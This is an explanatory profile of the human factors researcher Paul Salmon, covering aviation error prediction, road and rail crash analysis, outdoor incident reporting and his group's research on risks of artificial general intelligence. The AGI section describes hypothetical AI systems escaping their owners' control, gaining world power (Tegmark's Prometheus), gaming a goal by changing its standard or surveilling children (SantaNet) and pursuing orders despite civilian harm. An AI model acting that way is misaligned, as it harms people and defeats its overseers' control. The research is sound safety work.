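# Paul Salmon: from accident analysis to human factors research on artificial general intelligence

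## Who is Paul Salmon, and how did he come to human factors research?

Paul Salmon is a professor of human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, Australia, where he created the Centre for Human Factors and Systems Science. For almost 25 years he has studied how people at work, their equipment and the organisations around them contribute to accidents, and how better design could prevent some of them. Since 2019 he has also worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and perform the full range of human intellectual tasks. His group uses the term for human-level AI and anything above it.

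Salmon came to the AGI debate from safety work. He and his colleagues argue that society needs controls on AGI before anyone builds it. A control is anything that limits a risk, such as a design feature, a procedure, a standard or a law. Accident specialists already try to predict how an aircraft or a railway might fail before it is built, and the group wants to do the same for AGI. The University of the Sunshine Coast's profile, *Professor Paul Salmon*, lists a 2020 Australian Research Council grant for this work. Two of his co-investigators, Neville Stanton and Chris Baber, had already worked with him in Britain in the 2000s.

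### The ideas behind the work

Human factors and ergonomics (HFE) is the discipline that studies how people interact with tools, tasks and organisations, and designs these for safety, performance and wellbeing. For example, if a cooker has four burners in a square and four knobs in a row, people will keep turning the wrong knob even when told to be careful, so an HFE specialist moves the knobs. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society of Australia's *What is Ergonomics?* makes clear that the discipline is not confined to one industry, which helps to explain how one researcher could go from studying cockpits to studying football clubs.

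A sociotechnical system consists of the people, technologies, procedures and organisations that produce an outcome together. In a pharmacy, for example, whether a customer gets the right tablets depends on the doctor's prescription, the pharmacist, the software that prints the label, two similar boxes on the same shelf and the number of staff the owner put on the Saturday shift. If the customer gets the wrong tablets, the pharmacist's slip is the last event that led to the error, but rarely the whole explanation. Systems thinking applies this view generally, treating safety and accidents as the result of interactions across a whole system rather than of one faulty part or person.

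Distributed situation awareness applies the same view to knowledge. What a team knows about its situation is spread across several people and devices. On a family car journey, the driver watches the traffic, a passenger remembers which exit to take, and the phone on the dashboard has data about a jam ten kilometres ahead. No one has or needs all of this information, but problems arise when part of it doesn't reach the person who needs it in time.

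### From sports science to Brunel

Paul Salmon took a BSc in sports science and an MSc in applied ergonomics at the University of Sunderland, then a PhD in human factors at Brunel University. Football boot design first sparked his interest in the field, according to *Pushing the boundaries of Human Factors*, an interview with him on 1202 - The Human Factors Podcast. Boot design involves human factors because a boot has to suit the player's body, the task and the playing surface.

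At Brunel he worked under Stanton, who had moved into human factors after a first degree in occupational psychology. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Distributed Situation Awareness* (2008), Salmon thanks Stanton for the opportunity to work in academia and for encouraging him to take the PhD.

### Predicting pilot error

One of their early projects produced the Human Error Template, or HET, a method for finding the mistakes that a cockpit's design makes likely. In *Cutting human error in the air*, the journalist Lou Reade reported Salmon as saying that crashes from mechanical failure had fallen sharply, while those from human error had not. Some of these errors have an obvious source in the equipment. In certain aircraft of the 1940s, the landing gear switch looked identical to the wing flap switch and was right beside it. Many pilots moved the flaps by mistake and landed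 with their wheels up.

HET is meant for use before a regulator certifies an aircraft, when changing a control is still fairly cheap. The analyst first breaks a flight task, like an approach and landing, into small steps such as setting the airspeed, setting the altitude and lowering the gear. Next, they check each step against 12 error modes, including failing to carry out the step, carrying out the wrong one, and acting too early or too late. If an error looks credible, the analyst writes down what the pilot would do and what would follow, then judges how likely and how serious it is. If an error scores high on both, the analyst marks that part of the cockpit for redesign.

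On the Airbus A320 that crashed at Strasbourg, the same control set either the rate or the angle of descent, depending on which way it was pushed. An analyst going down the list for the step "set the rate of descent" would ask what happens if the pilot omits the step or does it late. At "wrong task executed", the analyst would see that a pilot who means to set an angle can set a rate instead. The Strasbourg crew set too high a rate of descent. Salmon told Reade that HET would have revealed the danger of the dual-function control. That is easy to believe, but he already knew the cause of the accident when he made this judgement.

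A better test compares predictions with errors that pilots actually make. In *Predicting pilot error* (2009), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues had analysts predict the errors in an approach and landing, using either HET or one of three existing methods. A method can do badly by missing real errors or by listing so many errors that pilots don't make that the list is useless to a designer. HET gave the most accurate predictions. Pooling the predictions of several analysts and methods beat the three existing methods, but not HET.

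This is decent evidence for a narrow claim. The people who built HET also ran the comparison, and Salmon told Reade that the data came from one flight task and one cockpit and that he hoped others would test HET more widely. In *Human error prevention*, Li, Harris and colleagues applied it to the go-around, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away, and collected 65 different errors across 17 steps. Two of the authors, Stanton and Don Harris, had been on the original team.

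Manufacturers do not seem to have adopted HET widely. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, an industry working group recommended that "industry should create a methodology" for analysing flight-crew error, and *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), takes up that recommendation. The working group would have had little reason to recommend this if HET had become standard practice in the intervening two decades.

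In 2007 the Royal Aeronautical Society awarded its Hodgson Prize for a paper on HET. The prize went to the whole research team, which came from universities in England, Ireland and Sweden. *Research contributes to advancements in air travel safety* (2008), a news item in an aerospace journal, names the consultancy Marshall Associates as another partner in the project.

### The defence group and the thesis

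Salmon's doctorate grew out of the Human Factors Integration Defence Technology Centre, one of several centres the UK Ministry of Defence set up for companies and universities to do research together. The centre had no single site. Aerosystems International led it, and its members included Lockheed Martin's UK arm, the missile maker MBDA and the universities of Birmingham, Brunel and Cranfield. Penney, in *Human factors integration and electromagnetic remote sensing enter programme*, put the contract at around £8 million over three years, with 92 research and development tasks planned. The first phase began in April 2003, and the University of Birmingham's *DTC* project page shows an extension to March 2012.

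The group's main theoretical product was distributed situation awareness, which Stanton, Stewart and 11 co-authors, including Baber, Harris and Salmon, set out in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*. They argued that each person or device in a system holds its own awareness, which may differ from everyone else's and still be compatible with it. Designers should therefore not always try to give everyone the same picture. In his thesis, Salmon tested this recent proposal on real teams.

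The thesis opens with a case of friendly fire. In the early hours of 25 March 2003, a British Challenger 2 tank defending a bridge on the edge of Basra in Iraq fired two shells at what its commander believed were enemy personnel around an ammunition bunker. The targets were two other British Challenger 2s, about 1,500 metres away. The first shell fell short. The second hit one tank's hatch and killed the men inside, and two other crew members suffered serious burns. The official inquiry listed a lack of situation awareness as one of the causes.

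Salmon found more than 30 definitions of situation awareness in the literature. The most widely used comes from the American researcher Mica Endsley, who describes it as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what they will do next. All of this happens inside one person, so on this reading the tank commander failed to know something. On the distributed reading, an investigator would ask who in the British force knew where the other two tanks were, how that knowledge could have travelled through radios, maps and headquarters, and where it stopped.

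Salmon used propositional networks to study such questions. An analyst transcribes what people say during a task, picks out the key words and draws them as points, joined by the relations between them. The analyst then marks who uses which points in each phase of the work. Others in the defence group also used the technique. *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System* (2008) covers the crew of a radar aircraft in simulated air battles, and its networks show awareness shifting between crew members from one phase of a battle to the next.

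Salmon observed electricity distribution crews, a multinational military experiment, and British Army staff planning operations with paper maps and with a new digital system. He found no sound scientific support for advocates' claim that digital planning would increase shared awareness in teams. During live exercises, the digital system showed some information inaccurately and some late, and users distrusted part of what they saw. Engineers and intelligence officers also used the same information about the enemy and the ground for quite different purposes.

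The thesis makes a good case that distributed awareness describes how teams work, but a weaker case that designing for it makes them work better. Salmon offered design guidelines but left it to future research to directly compare systems built for distributed awareness with those built for shared awareness. He also did not settle whether a device such as a mobile phone can be "aware", the point on which the theory is most open to objection.

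In 2008 the UK's Ergonomics Society gave its President's Medal to the defence centre's research group. Like the Hodgson Prize, the medal appears on several people's records. Coventry University's *Ergonomics Society President's Medal* page, for example, lists Harris as a recipient for the same work. By about then Salmon had left for Monash University in Melbourne, and he later moved to the Sunshine Coast.

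### The methods books and EAST

In an undated profile that was current in late 2026, the University of the Sunshine Coast credits Salmon with 23 co-authored books and more than 300 peer-reviewed journal articles. In an older profile, the university listed 14 books and over 180 articles. Several of the books are catalogues of methods. Salmon wrote the best known of these, *Human Factors Methods* (first published in 2005), with Stanton, Baber, Guy Walker and Dan Jenkins.

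The catalogue sorts methods by purpose, such as describing a task, predicting errors, measuring workload or assessing a team. An entry explains what the method is for, gives the procedure step by step with an example, and sets out its strengths, its weaknesses and the evidence that it works. Salmon had done similar work before. *Situation Awareness Measurement*, which he wrote with Stanton and colleagues for the defence centre, reviews how well the available measures of awareness suit command and control, and his thesis compares more than twenty of them against common criteria.

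Suppose a hospital is about to buy a new drug pump. Its safety officer might use a task analysis to list every step a nurse takes in setting the dose, then go through each step with an error checklist. If the officer is worried about the handover between pharmacy and ward, neither method will help much, and the officer needs one for analysing teamwork.

EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork), which came out of the defence group, is such a method. It describes a system as three linked networks. The task network shows the order of tasks and how they depend on each other. The social network shows who communicates with whom. The information network shows what information people and devices hold and pass on as the work proceeds, which gives a picture of distributed situation awareness. For the drug pump, an analyst could combine the networks and see that a change of dose reaches the ward only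 through one phone call between two busy people.

In a later extension, EAST Broken Links, the analyst breaks the connections in the description one at a time and predicts what would go wrong. Alison O'Brien, a doctoral student whom Salmon co-supervised, used it to study emergency services responding to natural disasters. She found that failures to pass information between tasks had more severe consequences than failures between the people and agencies involved, according to a summary on the University of the Sunshine Coast's *Professor Paul Salmon RP* page.

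These methods aren't tied to a particular machine, because they describe tasks, agents, information and purposes, which any organised activity has. HET is itself an adaptation of techniques from the nuclear and petrochemical industries. Salmon and his colleagues later used another general method, Work Domain Analysis, which maps a system's purposes, values, functions and physical objects, and the links between them. They used it to look for ways to disrupt illegal markets on the dark net, and a paper on that work won a cybersecurity prize in 2019.

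The same generality let the group apply its methods to AGI, where predictions are harder to test. HET's developers could compare their list of errors with mistakes pilots had made. Nobody has built AGI yet, so analysts have no such record and must rely on experts to decide which failures are credible.

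## What did his accident research at Monash and the Sunshine Coast find?

In Australia, Salmon turned from predicting errors to explaining past accidents. The earliest Australian grant on his University of the Sunshine Coast profile, shared with Michael Lenné of the Monash University Accident Research Centre in Melbourne, was for a 2008–2009 study of fatal road crashes. Salmon won a Monash research award in August 2012 and was still at Monash that October, when he and three colleagues presented *Through a different lens* (2012) at a road safety conference in New Zealand. A 2013 journal article lists the University of the Sunshine Coast as his employer, so he probably moved there in late 2012 or early 2013.

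### Driver error or the system

Road safety agencies have long responded to crashes, such as when a delivery rider runs a red light and hits a car, with education, fines and better engineering. Salmon and Read, in *An Introduction to Systems Thinking in Road Safety*, accept that road users' behaviour plays a direct part in crashes, but they want investigators to explain that behaviour too. In their study of delivery riders in the Australian state of Victoria, people in the industry pointed to time pressure, the apps' algorithms, missing bicycle lanes and gaps in employment law. Fining a rider changes none of these, so the next rider will face the same deadline.

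The theory behind this comes from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. He argued that everyone from ministers to front-line workers affects safety, and that financial pressure and workload gradually push people at every level towards riskier habits, until a small event sets off an accident. For example, a road authority might let maintenance slip for years, and then a cyclist swerves around a pothole into the path of a car.

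A critic could object that most people in the same system don't crash, so the person who does must have done something different.

### The crash at Kerang

On the afternoon of 5 June 2007, a semi-trailer drove into the side of a passenger train at a level crossing near Kerang, in northern Victoria. The truck tore open one carriage and hit the next. Eleven passengers died, and 14 others and the truck driver were injured.

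The crossing had working flashing lights and bells but no boom barriers. According to the state Chief Investigator's *Level Crossing Collision*, the lights came on when the truck was about 700 metres away, and a driver could see them from at least 300 metres. The truck driver began to brake only about 50 metres from the crossing. He refused to talk to the investigators. The only contributing factor they named was that, for unknown reasons, he did not respond to the warnings in time. A jury acquitted him in 2009 after hearing that he saw the crossing lights but thought it was safe to cross, the Otago Daily Times reported in *Aussie truck driver acquitted over fatal rail crash*.

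Salmon, Read and colleagues (2013), in *The crash at Kerang*, concluded that the truck driver, who was experienced and had a good record, kept going because he looked at the warning lights but did not at first take in that they were flashing. They explain this with schemas, the mental templates that people build from experience and use to interpret what they see. If a shop on your way to work is always shut, you may walk straight past on the day it opens. The driver usually reached the crossing at about one o'clock, and only four trains a day were scheduled on the line. On the day of the crash, a loading delay put him half an hour behind, and he reached the crossing at the same time as the train.

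This fits what the jury heard, but nobody can check what a man was thinking in those few seconds. It is also still an explanation of one driver's error. To cover the rest of the system, the team used an AcciMap, a diagram that places an accident's contributing factors on levels from government down to the scene. The analyst collects the factors, assigns each to one of six levels and draws lines from causes to effects. A simplified version for Kerang, using facts from the official investigation, might look like this:

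| Level | Factor at Kerang |
|---|---|
| Government policy and budgeting | The state announced a programme of flashing advance warning signs only after the crash |
| Regulators and associations | The Australian Standard for crossings did not cover curved approaches |
| Local government planning and budgeting | The shire, like the police and the track manager, had received a warning about drivers' behaviour at crossings, but this one still had no barriers |
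| Technical and operational management | The truck left its depot half an hour late; the speed limit at the crossing was 100 km/h |
| Physical processes and people's actions | The driver probably expected no train and responded too late |
| Equipment and surroundings | The road curved until about 100 metres before the crossing, the winter sun was almost straight ahead, and trees hid the train |

One line would run from the late departure to the truck arriving at the same time as the train, and then to the driver's slow response. Another would run from the gap in the standard to the curved approach, where the lights may have moved out of his direct line of sight.

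The best evidence for the systems view is the six near misses between trains and vehicles reported at this crossing between December 2005 and July 2006, before the crash, and the response to them. The train operator, V/Line, wrote to the police, the shire and the track manager. The police put an article in the local paper. The Public Transport Division of the state's Department of Infrastructure added the crossing to a priority list and assessed it, while the infrastructure manager inspected its condition and checked that the warning devices worked. If other drivers had come close to the same collision six times in eight months, one driver's carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

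The official investigators had already noted the curve, the glare, the late start and the near misses, so the systems analysis mostly changed what counted as a cause. In *Through a different lens*, Salmon and his colleagues applied AcciMap and two other methods to Kerang. They argued that such analyses reveal the role of governments, road rules and road designers, and so lead to broader remedies. Victoria had found some of those remedies without AcciMap. Within three weeks of the crash, the premier had promised 53 flashing advance signs, rumble strips at 200 crossings and changes to penalties. By October 2007, the Kerang crossing had boom barriers. The case supports the systems explanation of the crash, but it doesn't show that the method produces better remedies.

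Attributing the Kerang accident to many causes was also hard on the victims. The coroner recommended better warnings and blamed nobody, and SBS's *Kerang finding fails to lay blame* quotes victims who felt they still had no answers.

### The level crossing programme

The group wanted to know how crossings fail in general, beyond the Kerang crash. Lenné led an Australian Research Council project with Salmon, Stanton and Tom Triggs, which was worth A$960,000 and ran until 2015. Its partners were V/Line and several Victorian road and rail agencies. The researchers planned to collect data on how people use different kinds of crossing, partly by studying drivers on real roads, and then to model the crossings as systems.

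*A systems analysis of rail level crossings* broke down what a driver has to do at a passive crossing, which has only signs, and at an active one, which warns of an approaching train. It then used an error checklist to predict what could go wrong at existing crossings in Victoria. It found many ways the crossings could fail and several competing purposes. For example, a longer warning gives a heavy truck more time to stop but may tempt an impatient driver to cross before the train comes. In *Beyond the crossing*, Salmon, Lenné and colleagues examined Australian crossings with Cognitive Work Analysis, a family of methods that includes Work Domain Analysis. They suggested that a lack of systems thinking in crossing design and crash analysis might partly explain the lack of progress on collisions.

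Gemma Read began working with Salmon through this transport research. She has degrees in law and behavioural science and had worked on transport human factors since 2006, in government as well as universities, according to UniSC's *Dr Gemma Read*. Her Monash doctorate, completed in 2015, dealt with a practical weakness of Cognitive Work Analysis, which is meant to inform design but gives designers little guidance on turning an analysis into something that can be built. Read, Salmon and Lenné asked people who used the method what a toolkit to fill that gap would need, then outlined one in *Development of a systems-based human factors design approach for road safety applications*.

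Transport agencies have repeatedly funded the group's research. Victoria's railway crossing safety committee funded the study in *Behaviour by design* (Read, Liddell and colleagues, 2022). *Behaviour by design* treats human error as a consequence of problems in the system. Queensland's transport department funded an evaluation of level crossing cameras in 2025. This funding is good evidence that the agencies find the work useful, but not that the work has prevented collisions. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national investigator, has reached a similar view of human error. In a review of level crossing accidents, it attributed many drivers' mistakes to the normal variability of human performance and found that back-up engineering controls make passive crossings safer.

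### UPLOADS

UPLOADS (Understanding and Preventing Led Outdoor Accidents Data System) collects incident reports from schools, camps and adventure companies across Australia. These include incidents that few outsiders hear about, such as a child breaking a wrist at a school camp. Salmon led the system's development with more than 30 partner organisations, according to the Australian Research Council's *Understanding and preventing injuries in outdoor education and recreation*. The council gave the project two main grants, of A$319,000 and A$746,000, and providers began using the system in 2014.

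After an injury, an illness or a near miss, staff report what happened and what contributed to it. *A systems-based incident reporting system for understanding and preventing injury* (2019) describes how the system sorts these factors, and the links between them, across six levels, from the individual and the surroundings up to regulators and government. In effect, each report supplies material for an AcciMap. Providers also report how many people took part and for how long. Without those figures, a large company with 50 injuries would look more dangerous than a small one with ten, even if it had a hundred times as many participants.

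UPLOADS's *2022/2023 Annual Report* (2024) recorded 6.7 injuries, 2.6 illnesses and 0.8 near misses per 1,000 participation days. At that rate, a five-day camp for 100 children would have about three injuries, most of them minor. The near-miss figure is hard to believe, because people usually have more close calls than injuries. Staff are probably not reporting most near misses.

The reports also contain less about the wider system than the design allows for. Between 2014 and 2017, 35 organisations reported 1,367 injured people, and researchers found 2,234 contributing factors in the reports, fewer than two per injured person. Outdoors Queensland's *New infographics from UPLOADS* lists participants' decisions, the terrain, and equipment or clothing as the leading factors in more recent data on head and face injuries. An instructor filling in a form can see these factors at the scene, but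 may not know about decisions made elsewhere, such as a budget cut that removed a second instructor.

The Australian Research Council credits UPLOADS with reducing injuries, but the reported national rate rose from 4.6 injuries per 1,000 participation days in an earlier analysis to 6.7 later. More thorough reporting could explain the rise, so these figures don't show whether the programme reduced injuries. Its clearest effect is that the industry now has a standard national record of its incidents, which it lacked before. The software was hard to use at first, and after a 12-month trial, only four of the 18 users of the full version who answered a survey found it easy to use.

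### Net-HARMS

UPLOADS uses data from past incidents. Clare Dallat, a doctoral student at the Sunshine Coast, wanted outdoor providers to find risks before incidents happened. She had found that their risk assessments focused on front-line staff and rarely covered the rest of the system, according to the Outdoor Council of Australia's *Clare Dallat final thesis presentation*. She and Salmon, with Natassia Goode, developed Net-HARMS (Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System), a method for identifying risks in single tasks and then new risks that arise when those tasks affect one another.

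For a school swimming trip, the analysis might go like this:

1. The analyst lists the tasks. These include asking parents how well each child swims, deciding how many staff to send, and supervising the children in the water.
2. The analyst links tasks that depend on each other. Staffing depends on the parents' answers, and supervision depends on staffing.
3. The analyst checks each task against a list of ways it can go wrong, such as someone skipping it, doing it badly or passing on information too late. Here, some parents might answer late. The analyst judges how likely and how serious this is.
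4. The analyst follows the links and asks what each failure would do to the next task. Without the parents' answers, the school might assume that most of the children can swim and send two teachers, who then have to watch 15 weak swimmers. Net-HARMS treats this as an emergent risk, because it comes from the way the tasks interact.
5. The analyst proposes controls. The school could refuse to settle staff numbers until every parent has replied.

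An ordinary assessment might list drowning as the hazard and supervision as the control, and stop there.

In *Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared the method's predictions with accident data from the outdoor sector. The method identified almost all the risks involved in those accidents. In a later study, *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, the same researchers found high validity when they pooled several people's analyses. A small camp may be unable to do this because it may have only one person to do the analysis.

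Participants also predicted risks that were missing from the comparison data. Experts who reviewed these "false alarms" thought they might be credible risks. They may be right, because a rare accident can take decades to happen. But the long wait also makes the method hard to prove wrong, because a year without an accident doesn't refute a prediction that a later accident could confirm.

### Do systems analyses spread causes too widely?

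AcciMap is also hard to test. An analyst who has traced the causes of the Kerang crash back to the state transport budget could go on to include freight companies' delivery schedules, and then the customers who want cheap freight. All of these arguably contributed, but the diagram doesn't show how much each one did. A minister with money for one change therefore can't use it to decide whether to buy barriers or retrain drivers.

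Analysts may also disagree about what belongs on the map. Kate Branford, who tested AcciMap for a thesis at the Australian National University, warned that if an analysis misidentifies the problems, the corrective action may leave the system unsafe. Filho, Jun and Waterson say in *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (2018) that researchers rarely check for this.

To its credit, Salmon's group tested its methods and published the unfavourable results. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and their colleagues had 30 expert analysts use AcciMap, the rival method STAMP-CAST, or AcciNet, which Salmon's group had developed to overcome limitations of existing methods. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three, though agreement between different analysts was significantly higher with STAMP-CAST than with the other two. In *Are accident analysis methods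 fit for purpose?*, Hulme and his co-authors compared analyses with an expert reference version and concluded that none of the three methods reached satisfactory validity.

Supporters reply that people can act without a complete or fully measured map. *Systems Thinking in Transport Safety*, from the British transport research company TRL, advises analysts to include the important relationships without waiting to quantify everything. Stanton compared eight methods on a fatal collision between an Uber test vehicle and a pedestrian and recommended AcciMap. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, chose AcciMap for a trial of road crash investigation, as the *RCIP Feasibility Study* explains. However, Stanton is one of Salmon's closest collaborators, so his recommendation was not independent.

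Salmon, Hulme and colleagues also combined 23 published AcciMap analyses, in *The big picture on accident causation*, to see how far the same networks of factors recur in different industries. A factor that appears in many analyses is a better target for prevention than one that a single analyst identified in one accident.

The reply partly succeeds. An AcciMap is a good way to find causes an investigator would otherwise overlook, such as a gap in a standard. Choosing between remedies requires other evidence, such as a trial of barriers or a count of collisions before and after a remedy is introduced. The group may get some of this evidence from a project the Australian Research Council began funding in February 2026, which combines risk assessment and incident reporting in one system. Providers could then compare the risks they predicted with the incidents that followed.

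Another worry is that if everyone shares the responsibility, nobody has to answer for anything. Salmon helped write the Australasian College of Road Safety's policy statement *A new systems thinking approach to road safety* (2023), which calls for no-blame crash investigations but also for governments and their agencies to be accountable for road safety. It is fair to ask whether an investigation that blames nobody can hold an agency to account.

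### The centre, fellowships and honours

Salmon was still director of the Sunshine Coast's Centre for Human Factors and Sociotechnical Systems in November 2021, when Sunshine Coast News published *Acclaimed USC researcher focused on improving health, wellbeing and safety*. Read took over before it was renamed the Centre for Human Factors and Systems Science, and UniSC's *Gemma Read* lists her as its current director and a professor of psychology. This is why older biographies call Salmon the centre's "creator and director" and his current profile calls him only its creator.

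With a A$290,032 fellowship from the National Health and Medical Research Council for 2010–2014, Salmon applied distributed situation awareness, a concept from his doctorate, to road safety. In 2015, the Australian Research Council awarded him an A$850,000 Future Fellowship to apply systems thinking to the "fatal five", the behaviours that Australian road agencies blame for most deaths, such as speeding and driving while tired.

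A paper on Kerang won a best paper award at an aviation psychology symposium in 2012. UPLOADS won Salmon and his team the International Ergonomics Association's 2018 award for research impacting practice. The level crossing programme won the William Floyd Award from Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors in 2019, and a programme that brought the group's methods into healthcare won a Queensland Health award in 2022.

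Salmon received the Cumming Memorial Medal in 2016 from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society of Australia (HFESA), which awards it for highly esteemed research or practice in the field. A podcast biography in the Human Factors & Ergonomics (HFE) Hub's *An introduction to Systems Thinking to Optimise Safety* gives the year as 2017, but HFESA's own *Ron Cumming Memorial Lecture winners* lists Salmon under 2016 and Stephen Ward under 2017. *The Australian* newspaper has also repeatedly named Salmon the country's leading researcher in "quality and reliability", a ranking that uses publications and citations.

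## How did he and his colleagues come to study AGI, and what did they find?

Salmon seems to have come to study AGI through driverless cars and the work of Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher at the University of Central Florida. In April 2019, the journal *Ergonomics* published Hancock's *Some pitfalls in the promises of automated and autonomous vehicles* and Salmon's reply, *The horse has bolted!* In the reply's subtitle, Salmon said his own discipline had to catch up with autonomous vehicles and other advanced automation.

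### Hancock and the case for limits

Hancock had been writing about the subject for years. In *Automation* (2014), he complained that people still asked whether they could automate a task rather than whether they should. At a 2016 conference panel, recorded in Brill, Bliss and colleagues' *Matters of Ethics, Trust, and Potential Liability for Autonomous Systems*, he distinguished automation from autonomy. Automation follows largely fixed steps towards one of a few outcomes that its designers foresaw. An autonomous system learns and permanently changes what it can do, so its actions become harder to predict.

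A railway ticket barrier is automation because it will open for a valid ticket next year, as it does today. If a system learned from passengers' behaviour how to set fares and open gates, its designer could not say what it would be doing in a year.

Hancock expected such systems to evolve far faster than people do, so he wanted designers to set limits on them at once, but he predicted that nobody would. A year later, in *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017), he repeated the call and was no more hopeful that anyone would act on it.

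Hancock's argument is stronger than the usual HFE argument that fixing a design early costs less. An airline can ground an aircraft and move a badly placed switch, but a machine that keeps changing itself may no longer match the version people tested.

Salmon, Hancock and Carden (2019) argued for acting now in *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, published on 25 January 2019 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Tony Carden was then at the University of the Sunshine Coast and later worked at WorkSafe Victoria, the state's workplace safety regulator.

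Judging from these dates and titles, driverless cars seem to have led Salmon to AGI, but he and his colleagues give more general reasons. In the University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, they put the arrival of AGI at 2050 and argue that research has to start well before then if controls are to be ready. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023), which Salmon co-wrote, adds that road transport has historically reacted slowly to new technology, such as mobile phones.

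Hancock has since made larger claims. In *The Intentions of Washing Machines*, Harper takes the most important to be that a machine that learns will eventually become self-aware. The University of the Sunshine Coast likewise expects AGI to have worries and feelings. The case for controls doesn't depend on these claims, because a system with a badly chosen goal can do damage whether or not it feels anything.

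### The project and its three kinds of control

The Australian Research Council funded a three-year project from 2020, with A$460,522 under grant DP200100399. Scott McLean, a researcher at the Sunshine Coast, led two of its main studies. Chris Baber, who knew Salmon from the British defence group, joined from the University of Birmingham's School of Computer Science. The team set out to design and test three kinds of control:

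1. Controls on the people who design and develop AGI, to make sure that they build it safely.
2. Controls inside the AGI, such as common sense, morals and decision rules.
3. Controls in the wider system around it, such as regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and infrastructure.

Suppose a city wants an AGI to run its water supply. A law might require the developer to show test results to an independent body before anyone switches the AGI on. The AGI might have a built-in rule never to cut off a hospital. The city might also keep hand-operated valves and employ enough staff to turn them. Most people who worry about AGI think first of the built-in rule, while accident researchers are more likely to ask about the valves and the staff.

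In the earliest of the studies, *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021; first published online in 2020) asked whether HFE had anything to offer. They used Prometheus, a fictional AGI invented by the physicist Max Tegmark, as their case. In Tegmark's story, a small team builds Prometheus in secret and uses it to gain power over the world. Salmon and his co-authors considered what each of 15 categories of HFE method could contribute to the design of such a system. They concluded that every category could contribute, though some methods would need extending. Extending them makes sense because an analyst who lists the steps of a task assumes that the steps will stay the same, and an AGI might suddenly find a different way to do the job.

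This was a gentle test. Three HFE specialists judged their own discipline's methods against a story, and no category failed.

In December 2020, Salmon, McLean, Carden, Gemma Read and Jason Thompson, of the University of Melbourne, wrote a Christmas article for The Conversation about "SantaNet", an AGI that has to deliver gifts to all the world's deserving children in one night. SantaNet could do harm in several ways, although nobody gives it a harmful goal. To find out who deserves a present, it might secretly watch every child all year. It could also reduce the number of deliveries by raising the standard for good behaviour or tempting children to misbehave. To make enough toys, it might use up the Earth's resources.

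The last of these, an AGI that turns the planet into a paperclip factory, is an older example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the authors acknowledge. The raised standard is more useful to a safety specialist because it resembles something organisations already do. For example, a hospital can meet a waiting-time target by treating people faster or by changing who counts as waiting.

### What the 2021 review counted

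The team also wanted to know what other researchers had found. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, searched three databases on 26 August 2020 and found 136 records. Removing duplicates and articles that did not meet their criteria left 11. They found five more in those articles' reference lists, for a total of 16.

Eight of the 16 papers were philosophical discussions, five used modelling, two assessed existing risk standards or international law, and one was a survey of public opinion. Only three described what the AGI would do. McLean and colleagues considered this a serious weakness, because most risk assessment methods start from a description of the tasks and goals. They sorted the risks into six categories: AGI escaping its owners' control, unsafe goals, unsafe development in a race to be first, poor ethics, inadequate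 management, and threats to humanity as a whole.

The total is small partly because of the rules for inclusion. The team accepted only articles in peer-reviewed journals and excluded books, conference papers, reviews, reports and anything on arXiv, a website where AI researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish new work at conferences. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which they credit with shaping their thinking, was also ineligible. An earlier survey of catastrophic AGI risk cited 314 sources, and fewer than a third were peer-reviewed journal articles.

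They concentrated on journals because governments and bodies like the World Health Organization rely on peer-reviewed work, and policymakers may not take a risk seriously if few journals cover it. The review is therefore a fair guide to what a government adviser would have found in journals in August 2020, but a poor one to how much people knew about AGI risk. The group did not always make this distinction. In the later road study, McLean and colleagues cite the review as evidence that AI safety research lacked formal risk modelling for specific uses, and that some of the risks they found were new to the field. The review can't support either claim, because its search excluded most of the field's publications.

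### An imagined combat drone

Because descriptions of AGI were vague, the group invented a specific AGI system and analysed it in detail. HFE researchers call this an envisioned world. The first was an uncrewed combat aircraft run by AGI. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) presented it at a conference in Atlanta in a paper titled *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*.

They used Work Domain Analysis, a method the group had already applied to dark-net markets. It maps a system's purpose, values, functions and objects, and the links between them. For an ambulance service, the purpose might be to get sick people to treatment, and the values might include speed and crew safety. The functions would include answering calls and sending out vehicles, and the objects would include the vehicles and radios. Following a link down from a function shows how the service performs it, and following one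 up shows why.

In the "broken nodes" version, the analyst breaks one item on the map and asks what happens to the items linked to it. Without radios, the dispatcher can't redirect a crew. If the analyst removes crew safety from the values, the dispatcher might send an ambulance through floodwater to save two minutes. The service would still pursue its purpose, and its response times might even improve.

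The drone's most serious risks arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or when it became too intelligent for people to manage. Poor performance mattered less. In a hypothetical case, a drone ordered to destroy a missile launcher would fulfil its orders even if the strike endangered people in a neighbouring block of flats.

Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, added EAST Broken Links, which looks for failures in the flow of information. They sorted the risks into five categories:

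- **Sub-optimal performance:** the drone does its job badly.
- **Goal alignment:** the drone pursues its goals at the expense of other things that people value.
- **Super-intelligence:** the AGI becomes too capable for people to manage.
- **Over-control:** the trouble comes from too much control, not too little.
- **Enfeeblement:** people come to depend on the machine and lose abilities of their own.

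They argued that existing defence design processes could deal with most of the performance risks, but that the rest needed new controls of the three kinds the project had proposed. They also wrote that conventional safety management had never encountered goal alignment or super-intelligence risks. This is true of super-intelligence, but the claim about goal alignment is surprising, since Rasmussen's companies under financial pressure also pursue a goal at the expense of other values. The difference may be that a regulator can fine a company or close it down, whereas nobody knows whether similar measures would work on an AGI.

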